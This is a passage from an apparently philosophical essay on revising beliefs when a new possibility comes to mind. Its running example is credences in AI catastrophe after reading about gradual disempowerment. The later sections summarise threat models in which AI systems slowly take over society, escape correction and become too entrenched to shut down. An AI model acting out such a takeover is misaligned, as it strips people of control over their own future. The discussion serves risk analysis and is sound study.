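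Part of the disagreement is about whether gradual disempowerment is a separate risk. If it can happen without any AI system seeking power, solving the problem behind sudden takeover would not prevent it. It would then be more like the second tenant, a separate possibility. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the convincing versions mostly reduce to dangers already on the list. If so, gradual disempowerment is more like a new engraving on the same side of the coin, a new form of a risk already counted.

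Another weakness of the coin comparison is that nobody has a figure for AI catastrophe as secure as the 0.5 for a fair coin, which is based on the coin's symmetry and long experience of tossing coins. A person's general sense of how dangerous AI is probably depends partly on the dangers they could picture. Holding the total fixed can still be reasonable, but anyone who does so needs to be able to say what the total was based on.

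### Attitudes to things one has not thought of

The old credences are the same in both of Mahtani's examples, so she looks for the difference in attitudes that the person held unconsciously. In an extended version of the flat story, you run the kitchen tap, which disrupts the water supply to the shower, and the singer shouts at the landlord to fix it because "Bob and I are your tenants". You now know that there is a second tenant. If this is your first visit to what looks like communal accommodation, you are only mildly surprised. If you are a close friend of both men and have often stayed in their small, homely flat without hearing of anyone else, you are astonished.

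Bradley holds that a person can have no attitude to a proposition they are unaware of. On his view you had no attitude to OTHER in either version, so your different reactions have no psychological explanation. Mahtani argues that you did have a dispositional attitude, one that shows in how you would react or bet if the matter came up. In the same way, people still believe things while they are asleep, and someone who can't recall the answer to a quiz question may recognise it on hearing it. Mahtani leaves open whether to call the attitude to OTHER a credence. Calling it one would mean that many supposed cases of unawareness are not really unawareness.

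If it is a credence, ordinary conditionalisation can explain both examples. Something in the tone of the singing might bring a second tenant to mind and also be evidence for one. Your credence in TENANT was already higher given that tone than without it, so it rises when you hear the singing. Seeing a different coin with Stonehenge on it might bring STONEHENGE to mind, but your credence in TAILS given that sight was already 0.5, so it stays at 0.5.

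Applied to AI, this challenges the idea that readers of Kulveit and colleagues could not conditionalise because they had no earlier credence in gradual disempowerment. A reader who found the paper obvious may have had one, and an astonished reader may have had a lower one. One can ask how they would have bet in 2024 if offered odds on a permanent loss of human influence without any seizure of power, and which other bets they would have reduced to pay for it. The 0.05 should come from the credences behind those reduced bets.

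In practice that answer is hard to recover, because offering the bet brings the possibility to mind, and a reader who now knows the argument can't easily reconstruct what they would have said before. Mahtani presents her account as a sketch. She sets aside radically new concepts and childhood learning, and she admits that possibilities often come to mind without any new evidence, so there is nothing to conditionalise on. Reading an argument may be such a case. A philosopher who sees how three familiar propositions are related can change her mind about one of them without learning any new fact, and Mahtani regards such changes as a problem for Bayesians generally. Still, she doesn't need the sketch to make her negative point that something besides the old conscious credences has to explain why the two examples have different outcomes.

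### Sorting the categories first

Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, replies to Mahtani by dividing awareness growth into two stages. In awareness revision, the person works out how their new set of propositions relates to the old one, including which new propositions count as the same as which old ones. In belief extension, they assign credences to the propositions in the new set. Roussos argues that reverse Bayesianism belongs to the second stage and depends on the result of the first. Given that result, he thinks it can handle cases like Mahtani's.

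The coin example shows how this could work. You had one entry at 0.5, which you called LION or TAILS without distinguishing them. In the first stage, you decide that your reasoning about it concerned a side of the coin, so TAILS is its successor. Reverse Bayesianism then keeps HEADS and TAILS equal. In the flat example, your reasoning concerned two particular people, so BOB is the successor and the rule keeps LANDLORD and BOB equal.

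Steele and Stefánsson have criticised a different two-stage proposal, in which credences first change in proportion and then, in a separate learning event, shift again to reflect what the discovery suggests about the old possibilities. They object that the second event would be a change of mind with no apparent cause. This objection doesn't apply directly to Roussos's proposal, whose first stage concerns the identity of propositions.

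Roussos's formal model does not specify how people should match old propositions with new ones. He proposes that they match them conservatively, preserving any earlier reasoning about the structure of their awareness that the discovery has not disturbed, but he works this out only for a special case. The numbers for the reader with 0.15 in "AI catastrophe" therefore remain unsettled. The advantage is that the reader can ask what their old entries stood for, perhaps by consulting what they wrote at the time, before forming any view about how likely gradual disempowerment is.

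### A family of rules

All the answers so far can be written in one form. Let g be the credence in the new possibility and let w(A) be the share of g that comes out of an old possibility A:

P+(A) = P(A) − g · w(A),

where the weights w are zero or more and sum to 1 over the old possibilities, and no entry loses more than it had. Setting w(A) = P(A) gives (1 − g) P(A), which is proportional shrinkage. In the Other Tenant, where g is 0.2, LANDLORD and BOB each have a weight of 0.5. In the Other Tails, LION has a weight of 1 and HEADS a weight of 0.

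For AI, the total catastrophe credence rises only by what the new entry takes from "no AI catastrophe", because credence taken from the other catastrophes stays within the total. The new total is therefore the old total plus g times the weight on "no AI catastrophe". With proportional shrinkage that weight is 0.85, which again gives 0.1925.

Readers who are unsure how they were thinking can average the weights. Someone who finds taking the credence from takeover alone as plausible as taking it from every entry in proportion would give takeover a weight of 0.55. Their total would be about 0.171, halfway between the two results.

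A targeted transfer takes all of the reassigned credence from one category, and the table shows three such transfers. The last two columns show the credences of a more cautious reader, who had already set aside 0.05 for "some other AI catastrophe" and so began with a total of 0.20.

| Future | Original list | Transfer from takeover | Transfer from no AI catastrophe | List with a catch-all | Transfer from the catch-all |
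|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeover | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Misuse or war | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Some other AI catastrophe | no entry | no entry | no entry | 0.05 | 0 |
| Gradual disempowerment | not considered | 0.05 | 0.05 | not considered | 0.05 |
| No AI catastrophe | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Total catastrophe credence | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

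Transferring credence from takeover makes sense for a reader who had always pictured a sudden seizure of power but whose reasons had little to do with speed. Perhaps they put the chance of losing control at 0.10 because they thought people can't reliably control systems that outperform them at everything. Sudden takeover was then their LION, the only form of losing control they had imagined, although their reasons applied to other forms too. Misuse by humans has different causes, so it keeps its 0.05. The transfer makes sense even if this reader used the word "takeover" strictly, because it depends only on their reasons being general.

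On this view, gradual disempowerment is a share of the 0.10, so g cannot exceed 0.10, as on the loose reading of "takeover". A g of 0.05 means that half of all losses of control to AI would be gradual, and a reader who finds that too high would need a lower g. Any slow pathways recognized later would have to share the same 0.10. If gradual disempowerment and a second slow pathway each took 0.05 from takeover, nothing would be left for a sudden seizure of power.

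Taking the credence from "no AI catastrophe" makes most sense if takeover and misuse would happen faster than gradual disempowerment. They would then occur in the same futures whether or not a slower process was under way, so the slow process matters only in the remaining 0.85. A g of 0.05 then means that about 6 per cent of those futures end in gradual disempowerment, which is a modest claim. The transfer also makes sense if the reader estimated takeover and misuse directly and got 0.85 only by subtracting the results from 1. In that case they never examined the 0.85, and an overlooked danger would most naturally have been counted there.

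The assumption about timing is the weak point. If AI systems would otherwise have seized power in 2090, but people irreversibly lose their influence by 2060, the future counts as gradual disempowerment, so some of the credence must come from takeover too. This transfer also raises the total risk by the full g, more than any other rule in the family, so a reader who is wrong about the timing will overstate the danger.

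When a cautious reader transfers the credence from a catch-all, nothing else on the list changes. This reader expected to have missed something, had set credence aside for it, and now knows what some of it was. Their total credence in AI catastrophe stays at 0.20, and unlike the other two readers, they could treat the paper as ordinary evidence. Their final credences are the same as those of the reader who took 0.05 from "no AI catastrophe", but that reader's total had to rise by a third to reach 0.20.

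A catch-all has this effect only if it covers only catastrophes. If the 0.05 were for any future missing from the list, good or bad, the reader would not have counted it towards the total, and the total would rise from 0.15 to 0.20 when the 0.05 went to gradual disempowerment.

### Whether everyone needs a catch-all

Chloé de Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, holds that all awareness growth is refinement, even when it looks like expansion. In her example, a person given a wrapped book wonders whether it is a novel or a collection of poems. When the person, who has never heard of short stories, learns of them, de Canson says, their old category "something other than a novel or poems" splits into "short stories" and "something else still". The person can now tell apart possibilities they used to lump together, just as they would if they learned to distinguish prose poems from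 verse.

If this is right and reverse Bayesianism holds, the new credence can only come from the catch-all. Refinement leaves every old entry unchanged, so "novel" and "poems" keep their credence, as do takeover, misuse and "no AI catastrophe" in the AI example.

Many philosophers have avoided catch-alls because they think nobody could sensibly assign one a probability. People assign a probability to a hypothesis by comparing it with the evidence, which requires knowing what the hypothesis claims. De Canson replies that a person can know a good deal about a category without being able to list what is in it. If the friend who gave the book loves experimental literature, it probably isn't anything as ordinary as a novel. Physicists who know how many successful theories their predecessors abandoned have reason to bet on a theory that nobody has yet thought of. She adds that ordinary propositions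 can be just as difficult. Someone with no training in physics understands "supersymmetry" and "quantum gravity" no better than "something else".

She also argues that standard Bayesianism cannot avoid catch-alls, even if awareness never grows. A person who has a credence in a proposition must also have one in its negation, and the negation of "novel or poems" is a catch-all. Nobody objects to having a credence in "it will not rain", which has the same logical form.

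Steele and Stefánsson concede that this approach is more elegant than theirs, but they doubt that a catch-all is well defined and have two further objections. Some versions use placeholders for theories still to come, which limits in advance what a person could discover. They would also rather not build a catch-all into the model of a person's beliefs, because they think the model should leave open whether rationality requires one. Romanovskiy (2022), in *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that*, a master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, argues that people may include a catch-all but don't have to, and that those who do should not give it a definite prior probability, which would rule out the 0.05 in the table.

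The reader with the original list is a difficult case for de Canson because they believed that takeover, misuse and "no AI catastrophe" covered everything, and so had no catch-all to split. De Canson says such people have mistaken a claim that could be false for one that must be true. She sees this as part of an old problem for Bayesians, who require people to see every logical relation between their beliefs, and thinks awareness growth adds nothing new to it. This may well be a good defence of standard Bayesianism, but it doesn't help the reader with the numbers. It implies only that they should have had a category for other AI catastrophes from the beginning. It leaves open how much credence belonged in that category and which entries should have been smaller to make room, which the choice of weights was meant to settle.

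### Refilling an empty catch-all

The cautious reader ends with zero credence in the catch-all. Taken literally, this means they are certain that no kind of AI catastrophe exists beyond the three they can name, which is a strange conclusion to draw just after finding a danger they had missed. Conditionalisation can never raise that credence above zero.

The reader could restore the catch-all to 0.05 by shrinking every other credence in proportion. Takeover then falls to 0.095, misuse and gradual disempowerment to 0.0475 each, and "no AI catastrophe" to 0.76, so the total probability of AI catastrophe rises from 0.20 to 0.24. If each further discovery uses up the catch-all and the reader refills it the same way, the total T becomes 0.95T + 0.05 each time. It reaches 0.278 after the second discovery and passes one half after the tenth.

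That steady climb suggests a problem because the reader can predict it. Stefánsson, in a talk that draws on joint work with Steele, argues that rationality sharply limits how people can expect to respond to awareness growth they anticipate. One plausible limit is that nobody should expect to become more worried. A reader who already expects that finding a few more dangers will raise their credence to 0.30 should have a credence of 0.30 now.

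Refilling the reserve is reasonable when the discovery is evidence that the list was more incomplete than the reader had assumed. Steele and Stefánsson mention the economists Grant and Quiggin, who base the probability of a catch-all on a person's past experience of missing things. By that standard, a reader who set aside 0.05 as a formality and soon came across a danger that deserved all of it has learned that the reserve was too small. A reader who fully expected to find one such danger has learned much less, and has some reason to keep a smaller reserve than before, because one of the unknown dangers is now known.

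Most readers go wrong earlier, by giving the whole reserve to the first thing that fits it. In de Canson's account, the old category splits in two and "something else still" normally keeps a share. A cautious reader might give gradual disempowerment 0.03 and leave 0.02 for other risks they have missed, which keeps the total at 0.20. If they are convinced that gradual disempowerment deserves 0.05 and that 0.02 should stay in reserve, they need 0.07 but have only 0.05. The missing 0.02 has to come from the named entries, and if it all comes from "no AI catastrophe", the total rises to 0.22.

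## The view that no general rule decides

The readers in the running example ended with different totals because they had arrived at their old credences in different ways. Steele and Stefánsson think no general rule gives the correct new credences, even one that takes account of how a person was thinking, because a discovery can give a person reason to revise any of their old credences. Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, checks what the standard arguments for conditionalisation support when awareness grows, and comes close to the same conclusion.

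### Discoveries that bear on old questions

In Steele and Stefánsson's counterexamples to reverse Bayesianism, a person discovers something that bears on a comparison they had already made. Nineteenth-century physicists had never considered special relativity, but they had opinions about whether the measured speed of light depends on the observer's speed. Einstein's theory implies that it does not, and it changed those opinions.

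Hearing of the theory is enough to change the physicists' odds, although a defender could object that they changed their minds because they came to accept it, which is ordinary learning. In an invented example, a physicist gives 0.02 to the hypothesis that the measured speed of light is always the same. She then hears of relativity and gives it 0.10. Because relativity implies a constant speed, her credence in the constant speed must now be at least 0.10. If she would keep her old opinion supposing relativity is false, it is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.118. The odds against a constant speed have dropped from 49 : 1 to about 7.5 : 1 before she has seen any evidence for the theory.

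In their everyday example, your partner says she has to work late, and that evening you see her enter your best friend's house. You conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which hadn't occurred to you. Suppose you had given 0.6 to an affair, 0.3 to a warm friendship and 0.1 to mere acquaintance. You now think a party is as likely as not. If they are planning one, you would change these credences to 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, and if they aren't, you would leave them as they were. Averaging the two cases gives 0.35 to an affair and 0.55 to a warm friendship. You used to think an affair twice as likely as a warm friendship and now you think it less likely, which seems reasonable.

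Refinement can have the same effect. In the cinema example, it occurs to you that the film's language may be difficult or easy. You know the owner is simple-minded, so you expect easy language, which you associate with thrillers. If your credence in easy language is 0.8, and your credence in a thriller is 0.7 given easy language and 0.2 given difficult language, then your overall credence in a thriller rises from 0.5 to 0.6. Reverse Bayesianism would have kept thrillers and comedies equally likely.

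### Rigidity and the restricted rule

The physicist and the suspicious partner do have something in common that a defender might hold on to. Both kept their old opinions on the supposition that the new idea was wrong. Steele and Stefánsson therefore consider retreating to awareness rigidity, the more basic principle behind reverse Bayesianism, which they write as

P+(A | T\*) = P(A) for every old proposition A.

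T\* stands for "how things were before". It is the proposition that covers the fewest possibilities now, among those that were true in every possibility the person used to recognise. When dramas are added to the cinema example, T\* is "thriller or comedy". For the physicist, T\* is the old physics, and her credence in a constant speed given the old physics is still 0.02. She satisfies rigidity while violating reverse Bayesianism.

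They reject the principle for refinement because it forbids any old credence to change when every old possibility splits, and the film example shows that such a change can be reasonable. They leave the question open for expansion. They suspect that a discovery could alter a person's outlook so much that even the conditional credences change, but they offer no clear case of it. Only the expansion version matters in the running example, where rigidity means that the old credences shrink proportionally.

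Steele and Stefánsson explain these failures by arguing that when a person's list of basic propositions grows, every possibility changes, including those that make up familiar propositions such as "thriller", so no clear boundary separates the credences a discovery affects from those it doesn't. This can't be the whole explanation, since the list also grows in cases where nobody thinks the old credences should change. Steele and Stefánsson themselves hesitate to read too much into the formal model, and their argument rests mostly on the examples.

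Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, their short book on the subject, keep the rule for evidentially irrelevant discoveries, with an added condition. In symbols, where N is the proposition that at least one of the newly noticed propositions is true, a discovery is evidentially irrelevant to A versus B if either

- P+(A | N) = P+(B | N) = 0, or
- P+(A | N) / P+(B | N) = P(A) / P(B).

If a discovery is irrelevant in this sense, and rigidity holds for A and B in particular, the old ratio must survive. The proof for an expansion takes one line, because

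P+(A) = P(A) · P+(T\*) + P+(A | N) · P+(N),

and the same holds for B. Under the first condition the last term is zero for both, and under the second it is the same multiple of P(A) as of P(B). Either way P+(A) and P+(B) are equal multiples of the old credences.

If you are deciding whether to rent a flat and realise that the landlord might sell it, your odds of noisy against quiet neighbours stay the same, because a sale has no bearing on noise. The surprise party fails the test, because an affair was twice as likely as friendship before you thought of a party but is only an eighth as likely if there is one.

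The rigidity clause was added because Mahtani's coin example defeated an earlier version of the rule. In that example, your credence in LION, supposing the coin lands on heads or a lion, falls from 0.5 to 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375, so rigidity fails for LION and the rule no longer applies. Steele and Stefánsson acknowledge that this repair has the drawback that the two conditions now entail the conclusion by logic alone. The rule therefore describes when ratios survive but does not require anyone to preserve them. In the running example, the first condition holds automatically because the old entries all exclude gradual disempowerment. That leaves only the question of whether rigidity holds for takeover and misuse, which the rule does not answer.

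### Awareness growth or later learning?

One reply open to defenders is that the propositions in these cases have changed. When a physicist in 1890 said "the speed of light is constant", she meant a different proposition from the one she meant after hearing of Einstein, so no ratio between the same two propositions has changed. Steele and Stefánsson object that this makes the rule nearly empty. The physicist saw it as the same hypothesis before and after, and a rule about her beliefs should respect that.

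Another reply is that you were reasoning badly to begin with, because you knew that the cinema owner was simple-minded and so should have expected a thriller all along. They answer that you had most of what you needed for the inference but hadn't thought of language as one of the ways in which a film can be difficult, and that noticing this is awareness growth. They add that if the old credences were flawed, it is hard to see why anyone should be required to preserve the ratios between them.

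The most promising reply is that each case contains two events. First your awareness grows, which preserves every old ratio, and then you learn something that shifts the ratios. On this account, you gave the surprise party some credence while keeping an affair twice as probable as friendship, and only afterwards took in what a party would imply about the two of them. Steele and Stefánsson object to such two-stage accounts that the second change has no apparent cause. Their objection applies here, since you received no new information after your friend's remark.

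Some economists have built models with this two-part structure. *Unforeseen Evidence* (Piermont, 2019) describes a person who follows reverse Bayesianism but whose later beliefs reflect both ordinary updating and expanded awareness. An observer who compares beliefs before and after will find the old ratios intact only if the updating changed nothing. *Dynamic Awareness* (Halpern and Piermont, 2020) partly explains where the extra learning might come from. It models people who can reason about their own unawareness. A discovery can make them more uncertain, because they may not know how to interpret the new propositions, but it can also make them less uncertain, because they learn something about what they had been missing.

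This gives the second event a cause, at least for people who had wondered whether their list was complete. It doesn't fit the surprise party very well, because you learned little about your own ignorance that would favour friendship over an affair. Instead, you gained an innocent explanation for something you already knew about, your partner's visit.

The two-event reply also makes the rule mostly useless. If the second event can change credences by any amount, every final distribution is compatible with reverse Bayesianism. A reader of Kulveit and colleagues could shrink all the old credences in proportion, to 0.095, 0.0475 and 0.8075, and then "learn" their way to 0.05, 0.05 and 0.85, the same credences they would have if the new possibility's whole share had come from takeover. The rule would have constrained only an intermediate stage that nobody acts on. Romanovskiy accepts that reverse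 Bayesianism has exceptions and that no exceptionless rule is likely to be found, but argues that it can still serve as one part of a general procedure. If the reader starts from proportional shrinkage, any further adjustment is at least visible, and so is the need to give a reason for it.

### Six arguments and three norms

Conditionalisation is supported by arguments as well as intuition, and reverse Bayesianism might inherit some of that support. Pettigrew tests this idea with six arguments that all support conditionalisation when a person gains evidence. Three are practical, based on the decisions that credences lead to, and three are epistemic, based on accuracy or a similar measure of epistemic value. A credence is accurate if it is close to 1 in a truth or close to 0 in a falsehood. Each practical argument has an epistemic counterpart that supports the same norm.

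Peter Brown's argument, which has an epistemic version by Hilary Greaves and David Wallace, compares plans for revising credences. Each possible world on the person's list determines what evidence they would receive, and so what credences the plan would give them and what they would then choose. Weighting the results by the old credences shows that planning to conditionalise does best in expectation. This calculation can't be done when awareness grows, because the worlds on the old list don't specify which new ideas the person will have, so no plan for responding to new ideas has an expected value. The argument then supports only what Pettigrew calls Anything Goes, the norm that places no constraint on the new credences.

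One could try to fill the gap by extending the old credences to cover the ways awareness might grow. Brown's argument would then support leaving all the old credences unchanged. Pettigrew replies that this begs the question, because it assumes that the new credences should be judged by an extension of the old ones.

David Lewis argued that unless a person's present credences are a weighted average of the credences they might later adopt under their plan, somebody can sell them a set of bets, some now and some later, that loses money whatever happens. Pettigrew calls the weighted-average requirement the Weak Reflection Principle. It also applies to awareness growth, but it allows very odd plans. Suppose a reader uses "AI takeover" loosely and gives it a credence of 0.10. They may plan to cut it to 0.05 if somebody points out that takeovers can be gradual, and move the difference to "no AI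 catastrophe", provided that some other discovery would make them raise it to 0.15 by taking the difference from "no AI catastrophe". The average of the two is 0.10, so the plan satisfies the principle, although there is no good reason for either change. Since people rarely have such a plan in mind, one can always invent an alternative discovery that makes their actual revision appear to comply.

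Dmitri Gallow's argument, which also has a practical version, recommends the new credences with the highest expected accuracy, calculated from the old credences and without considering plans. When evidence rules out some worlds, the person stops caring about accuracy in them, and the result is conditionalisation. A refinement rules out no worlds, so the old credences have the highest expected accuracy on the old questions, and the person should keep them. Pettigrew calls this norm Conservatism. Like reverse Bayesianism, it implies that the loose reader's takeover entry should stay at 0.10.

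He thinks this is too strict. Suppose you know nothing relevant to your friend Jan's politics, so you assign a third of your credence each to her being a liberal, a centrist and a conservative. Then you learn that liberals divide into ordoliberals, who want the state to maintain the rules of a competitive market, and classical liberals. You might reasonably give each of the four positions a quarter. That raises your credence that Jan is some kind of liberal from a third to a half, which both Conservatism and reverse Bayesianism forbid.

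Gallow's argument doesn't apply to an expansion, because the old credences cover only part of the possibilities the person now recognises and so can't be used to work out which new credences to expect most from. A reader who treats gradual disempowerment as an expansion is left with Anything Goes from Brown and Gallow, and a condition from Lewis that almost any revision can meet.

### When old credences lose their authority

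Even the stricter arguments depend on the assumption that a person may use their old credences to evaluate the new ones. Pettigrew asks what justifies this. Some philosophers hold that a body of evidence supports exactly one set of credences. They don't need a rule for awareness growth, since they can ask what the evidence supports once the new possibility is included. Pettigrew's question is for those who think several sets of credences may be rational on the same evidence. On that view, a person's credences have no special standing except that they are that person's, the view of the world they currently "inhabit".

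Pettigrew says that illness, bereavement and political upheaval can make people stop inhabiting their beliefs, and he thinks that a new idea can have a similar, usually much milder effect. New evidence does this less often because people have usually considered in advance that they might receive it. They can't do this with a specific new possibility, because considering it would mean they were already aware of it. The effect is normally limited to related beliefs. Learning of a new political position may undermine your credences about Jan's politics, but it doesn't change your beliefs about breakfast or the number of white rhinos.

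He describes one way old credences can be shown to be defective, and it applies to the running example. Suppose a bookmaker sells tickets that each pay £1 if a certain future comes about. Before reading Kulveit and colleagues, the reader regards 10p as a fair price for the ticket on sudden takeover, 5p for misuse or war and 85p for "no AI catastrophe". Buying all three costs the reader £1 and can't bring a profit. If any of the three futures happens, one ticket pays £1 and the reader breaks even. If gradual disempowerment happens, no ticket pays and the reader loses £1.

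Pettigrew concedes that this kind of argument is less compelling than the usual kind, in which the loss is certain. It shows that a reader who takes the new possibility seriously can't keep all the old numbers, but not which numbers should replace them. After proportional shrinkage the fair prices of the three old tickets are 9.5p, 4.75p and 80.75p, and after a transfer from takeover they are 5p, 5p and 85p. Both sets add up to 95p, so with a fourth ticket at 5p the reader breaks even in every future. The argument doesn't apply to a reader who uses "AI takeover" loosely, because their takeover ticket pays out on the gradual version too.

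Pettigrew thinks that when old credences lose their authority is a matter of psychology, and that no norm settles it. He suggests it usually happens when a person realises that, had they known of the new possibility from the start, they would have had different ur-priors (the credences someone would start from before taking any evidence into account), and that updating those on all their evidence since would have given them different credences from the ones they have now. They are then free to begin again, for instance by setting ur-priors over the longer list of possibilities and conditionalising on everything they have learned.

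Suppose, again with invented numbers, that you once heard Jan praise low taxes. You think 80 per cent of conservatives and classical liberals would do so, and 20 per cent of centrists and ordoliberals. On the old list, which treated liberals as one group at 50 per cent, your credences after this evidence were 5/15 for liberal, 2/15 for centrist and 8/15 for conservative. If you start again with a quarter for each group on the new list, you get 0.1 for ordoliberal, 0.4 for classical liberal, 0.1 for centrist and 0.4 for conservative. The ratio of centrist to conservative is still 1 : 4, but the ratio of liberal to conservative has doubled, from 5 : 8 to 5 : 4. The test can therefore preserve some of the old comparisons and overturn others, depending on how the original credences came about. Applying it to AI forecasts means looking at how people made their estimates.

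The example also shows a weakness in giving equal credence to every position on the list, which is that a group gains credence merely because somebody has found a distinction within it. Dividing conservatives into four kinds would have made Jan look like a conservative. Pettigrew knows that political labels are contested for reasons like this, and concludes that the standard levels of classification deserve no special respect. That leaves open which list to start from. A reader who splits gradual disempowerment into economic, cultural and political versions shouldn't think it three times as likely as before.

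Pettigrew also considers the objection that his view permits arbitrary changes of mind. Suppose your credence in rain tomorrow is 0.3, and later, with no new evidence, you switch to 0.7. Holding 0.5 throughout would have been more accurate whether or not it rains, with a total squared error of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 instead of 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. He replies that by the time you reconsider, a constant 0.5 is no longer available. You can only stay at 0.3 or move, and neither is sure to be better. This is a good answer to the charge of irrationality, but it also shows how permissive the view is. Two readers with the same old credences, one who still trusts them and one who doesn't, can respond differently to Kulveit and colleagues without either making a mistake.

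### A little doubt about the prior

The economist Burkhard Schipper is more friendly to reverse Bayesianism, but he has found a way it can seem to fail even when a person applies it faithfully. In a preliminary note, *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism* (2025), he considers someone who isn't quite sure of their own credences. They have several sets of credences in mind, give each a degree of confidence, and act on the set they are most confident in.

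His abstract example can be applied to AI risk. Suppose a reader is 90 per cent confident that takeover is twice as likely as misuse or war, and 10 per cent confident that the two are equally likely. They act on the first view. Then they read about gradual disempowerment. Reverse Bayesianism does not fix g, so a reader who holds the first view might find ten different values equally plausible. Each combination of the first view with one of those values then gets 9 per cent of the reader's confidence. If a reader who holds the second view would find only one value of g plausible, that combination gets the full 10 per cent and is the most probable of the eleven. The reader switches to it and now treats takeover as just as likely as misuse or war.

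The reader followed the rule at every step. Each version of the old credences kept its ratios, and the reader still has 90 per cent confidence in one view and 10 per cent in the other. To an observer, however, the reader seems to have changed the odds of takeover for no reason. This can happen however little the reader doubts the first view. With 99 per cent confidence in it and a hundred values of g, each combination gets 0.99 per cent, which is less than the rival's 1 per cent.

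The result depends on the reader choosing the single most probable combination. Someone who averaged over all eleven would stay close to the old ratio, and would keep the same weighted average exactly if both views gave gradual disempowerment the same credence on average. Schipper admits that choosing one combination gives the procedure "a non-Bayesian flavor". He presents the result as either a criticism of reverse Bayesianism or a generalisation of it, and suspects that the original rule is best suited to discoveries that do not transform how a person sees the world. He still expects the rule to become more popular. Economists who study, for example, which contracts a firm should offer need a way to compare the odds people assign before and after they become aware of something, and the rule supplies one. That is a good reason to use it in a model, but it does not give someone with real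 doubts about their old estimates a reason to keep them.

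## Where gradual disempowerment sat in earlier AI risk estimates

Some people who worried about AI before January 2025 were already worried, at least in part, about gradual disempowerment. Whether the paper by Kulveit and colleagues introduced a new possibility to a particular forecaster depends on what that forecaster had read and what they meant by the terms in their forecasts. How they arrived at their estimates then affects which credences should fall.

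### Slow losses of control in earlier writing

Kulveit and colleagues list several forerunners. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom described an existential risk in which evolutionary development slowly erodes human potential or core values. In 2016 the blogger Scott Alexander imagined an "ascended economy", in which automated companies sustain one another without people.

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) went much further. Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI systems do what people intend, thinks failure probably won't look like a malicious system quickly overpowering humanity. The first half of his essay contrasts goals that are easy to measure with goals that are not. A campaigner can use trial and error to find the message that gets Bob to vote for Alice, but trial and error can't tell Bob whether electing her would help create the society he wants. Machine learning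 makes trial and error far more powerful, so measurable goals increasingly displace the things people care about.

In Christiano's scenario, companies pursue profit until it comes mostly from manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Police forces reduce complaints, eventually by suppressing them. For a while people repair the measures, but in time the repairs become too complicated for human reasoning, and machines start making them, also by trial and error. A state that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. Educated people disagree about whether things are going badly, partly because everyone is getting richer. Christiano thinks there may be no particular moment when everyone recognises the failure, and humans end up without any real ability to influence society's course.

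In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he explained why such a handover would be hard to reverse. Once people have delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI employees, they have created a collective system much more powerful than themselves, and almost everyone doing anything in the world is an AI that doesn't want people to undo the change.

This is most of the argument that Kulveit and colleagues made six years later. But Christiano presents it as a problem that arises "if we fail to solve intent alignment", meaning if AI systems do not try to do what people want. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the drift can happen even while every system follows its instructions, so aligning individual systems is not enough. Readers of Christiano's essay could already picture a slow loss of control if alignment failed, and the 2025 paper extended that worry to futures where alignment succeeds.

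*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), by Berkeley researcher Andrew Critch, comes closer to that second case. It describes a "production web" that forms as software learns to do managers' jobs and companies that don't adopt it fall behind. Highly automated companies begin to trade mostly with one another, and within a few years they replace their human workers, with generous severance packages. Regulators can't follow the transactions, and because goods are cheap and plentiful, nobody can show the consumer harm that competition law requires. By the time people agree that the companies are not serving them, the facilities are too well defended and too necessary to shut down. The companies then use up resources that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water, until nobody survives.

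Critch then retells the story twice, once with engineers automated before managers and once with banks that automate themselves instead of being bypassed, and it ends the same way each time. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant, which will probably get there even if one member wanders off, no matter who is in front. Competitive pressure is similarly robust, so aligning or shutting down one system or one company would not be enough.

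Critch's production web is arguably another alignment failure. A company truly aligned with its owners might join the web and automate everything, but it would still spend the proceeds on what its owners want. Critch's companies don't do this because their real objectives are opaque parameters that training tuned for productive business. If so, someone who had read about the production web would again have placed slow loss of control among the futures where alignment fails.

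In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch (2024) expects between 1 and 10 per cent of people to tolerate an economy that no longer serves humans, some because they care more about their own goals and some because they welcome machines as successors. AI systems could obey these people perfectly and still push everyone else aside. The scenario is therefore possible without misalignment, but it depends partly on what a minority of humans choose to do.

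In the same essay, Critch estimated the risk from the slow route separately. He put the chance of extinction through losing control of one of the first artificial general intelligences at about 35 per cent. He gave an additional 50 per cent to humanity gradually ceding control afterwards and dying out as a result, which left a 15 per cent chance of survival. In the comments, he confirmed that the two figures do not overlap. He counts extinction by way of an automated economy in the 35 per cent if it results from an early loss of control, since nobody could have prevented it after that point.

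A person who held these credences in October 2024 did not need to add a new hypothesis when Kulveit and colleagues published three months later. They already gave the slow route half of their total credence, or about 77 per cent if an early disaster was avoided (0.50 out of 0.65). Whether or not the paper persuaded them, they could update by conditionalisation. Critch's figures are far higher than most people's, and he was forecasting extinction, which is narrower than a permanent loss of influence. But they show that at least one forecaster had already considered the slow route and assigned it a probability.

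In 2024 the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh drew a related distinction between "decisive" risks from AI, which are abrupt, and "accumulative" ones. In Jedlička's summary, accumulative risks are less severe harms, including manipulation, surveillance, security threats and economic disruption, that build up and weaken society until something triggers an irreversible collapse. Kulveit and colleagues also cite this work as a forerunner, but their scenario ends differently. In its less extreme version, the economy grows and looks healthy while people lose their say in it. Readers of Kasirzadeh's work had considered slow causes, but may have imagined a crash at the end.

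Many people could have known Christiano's essay well and still given a single probability for "AI takeover" without saying whether it included the slow scenario. Their awareness did not grow in 2025, so strictly speaking no rule for awareness growth applies to them. They still need to know whether their number included the slow scenario or in effect gave it zero probability. If it gave it zero, Karni and Vierø would treat them as if they had just become aware of the scenario.

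### What the old labels covered

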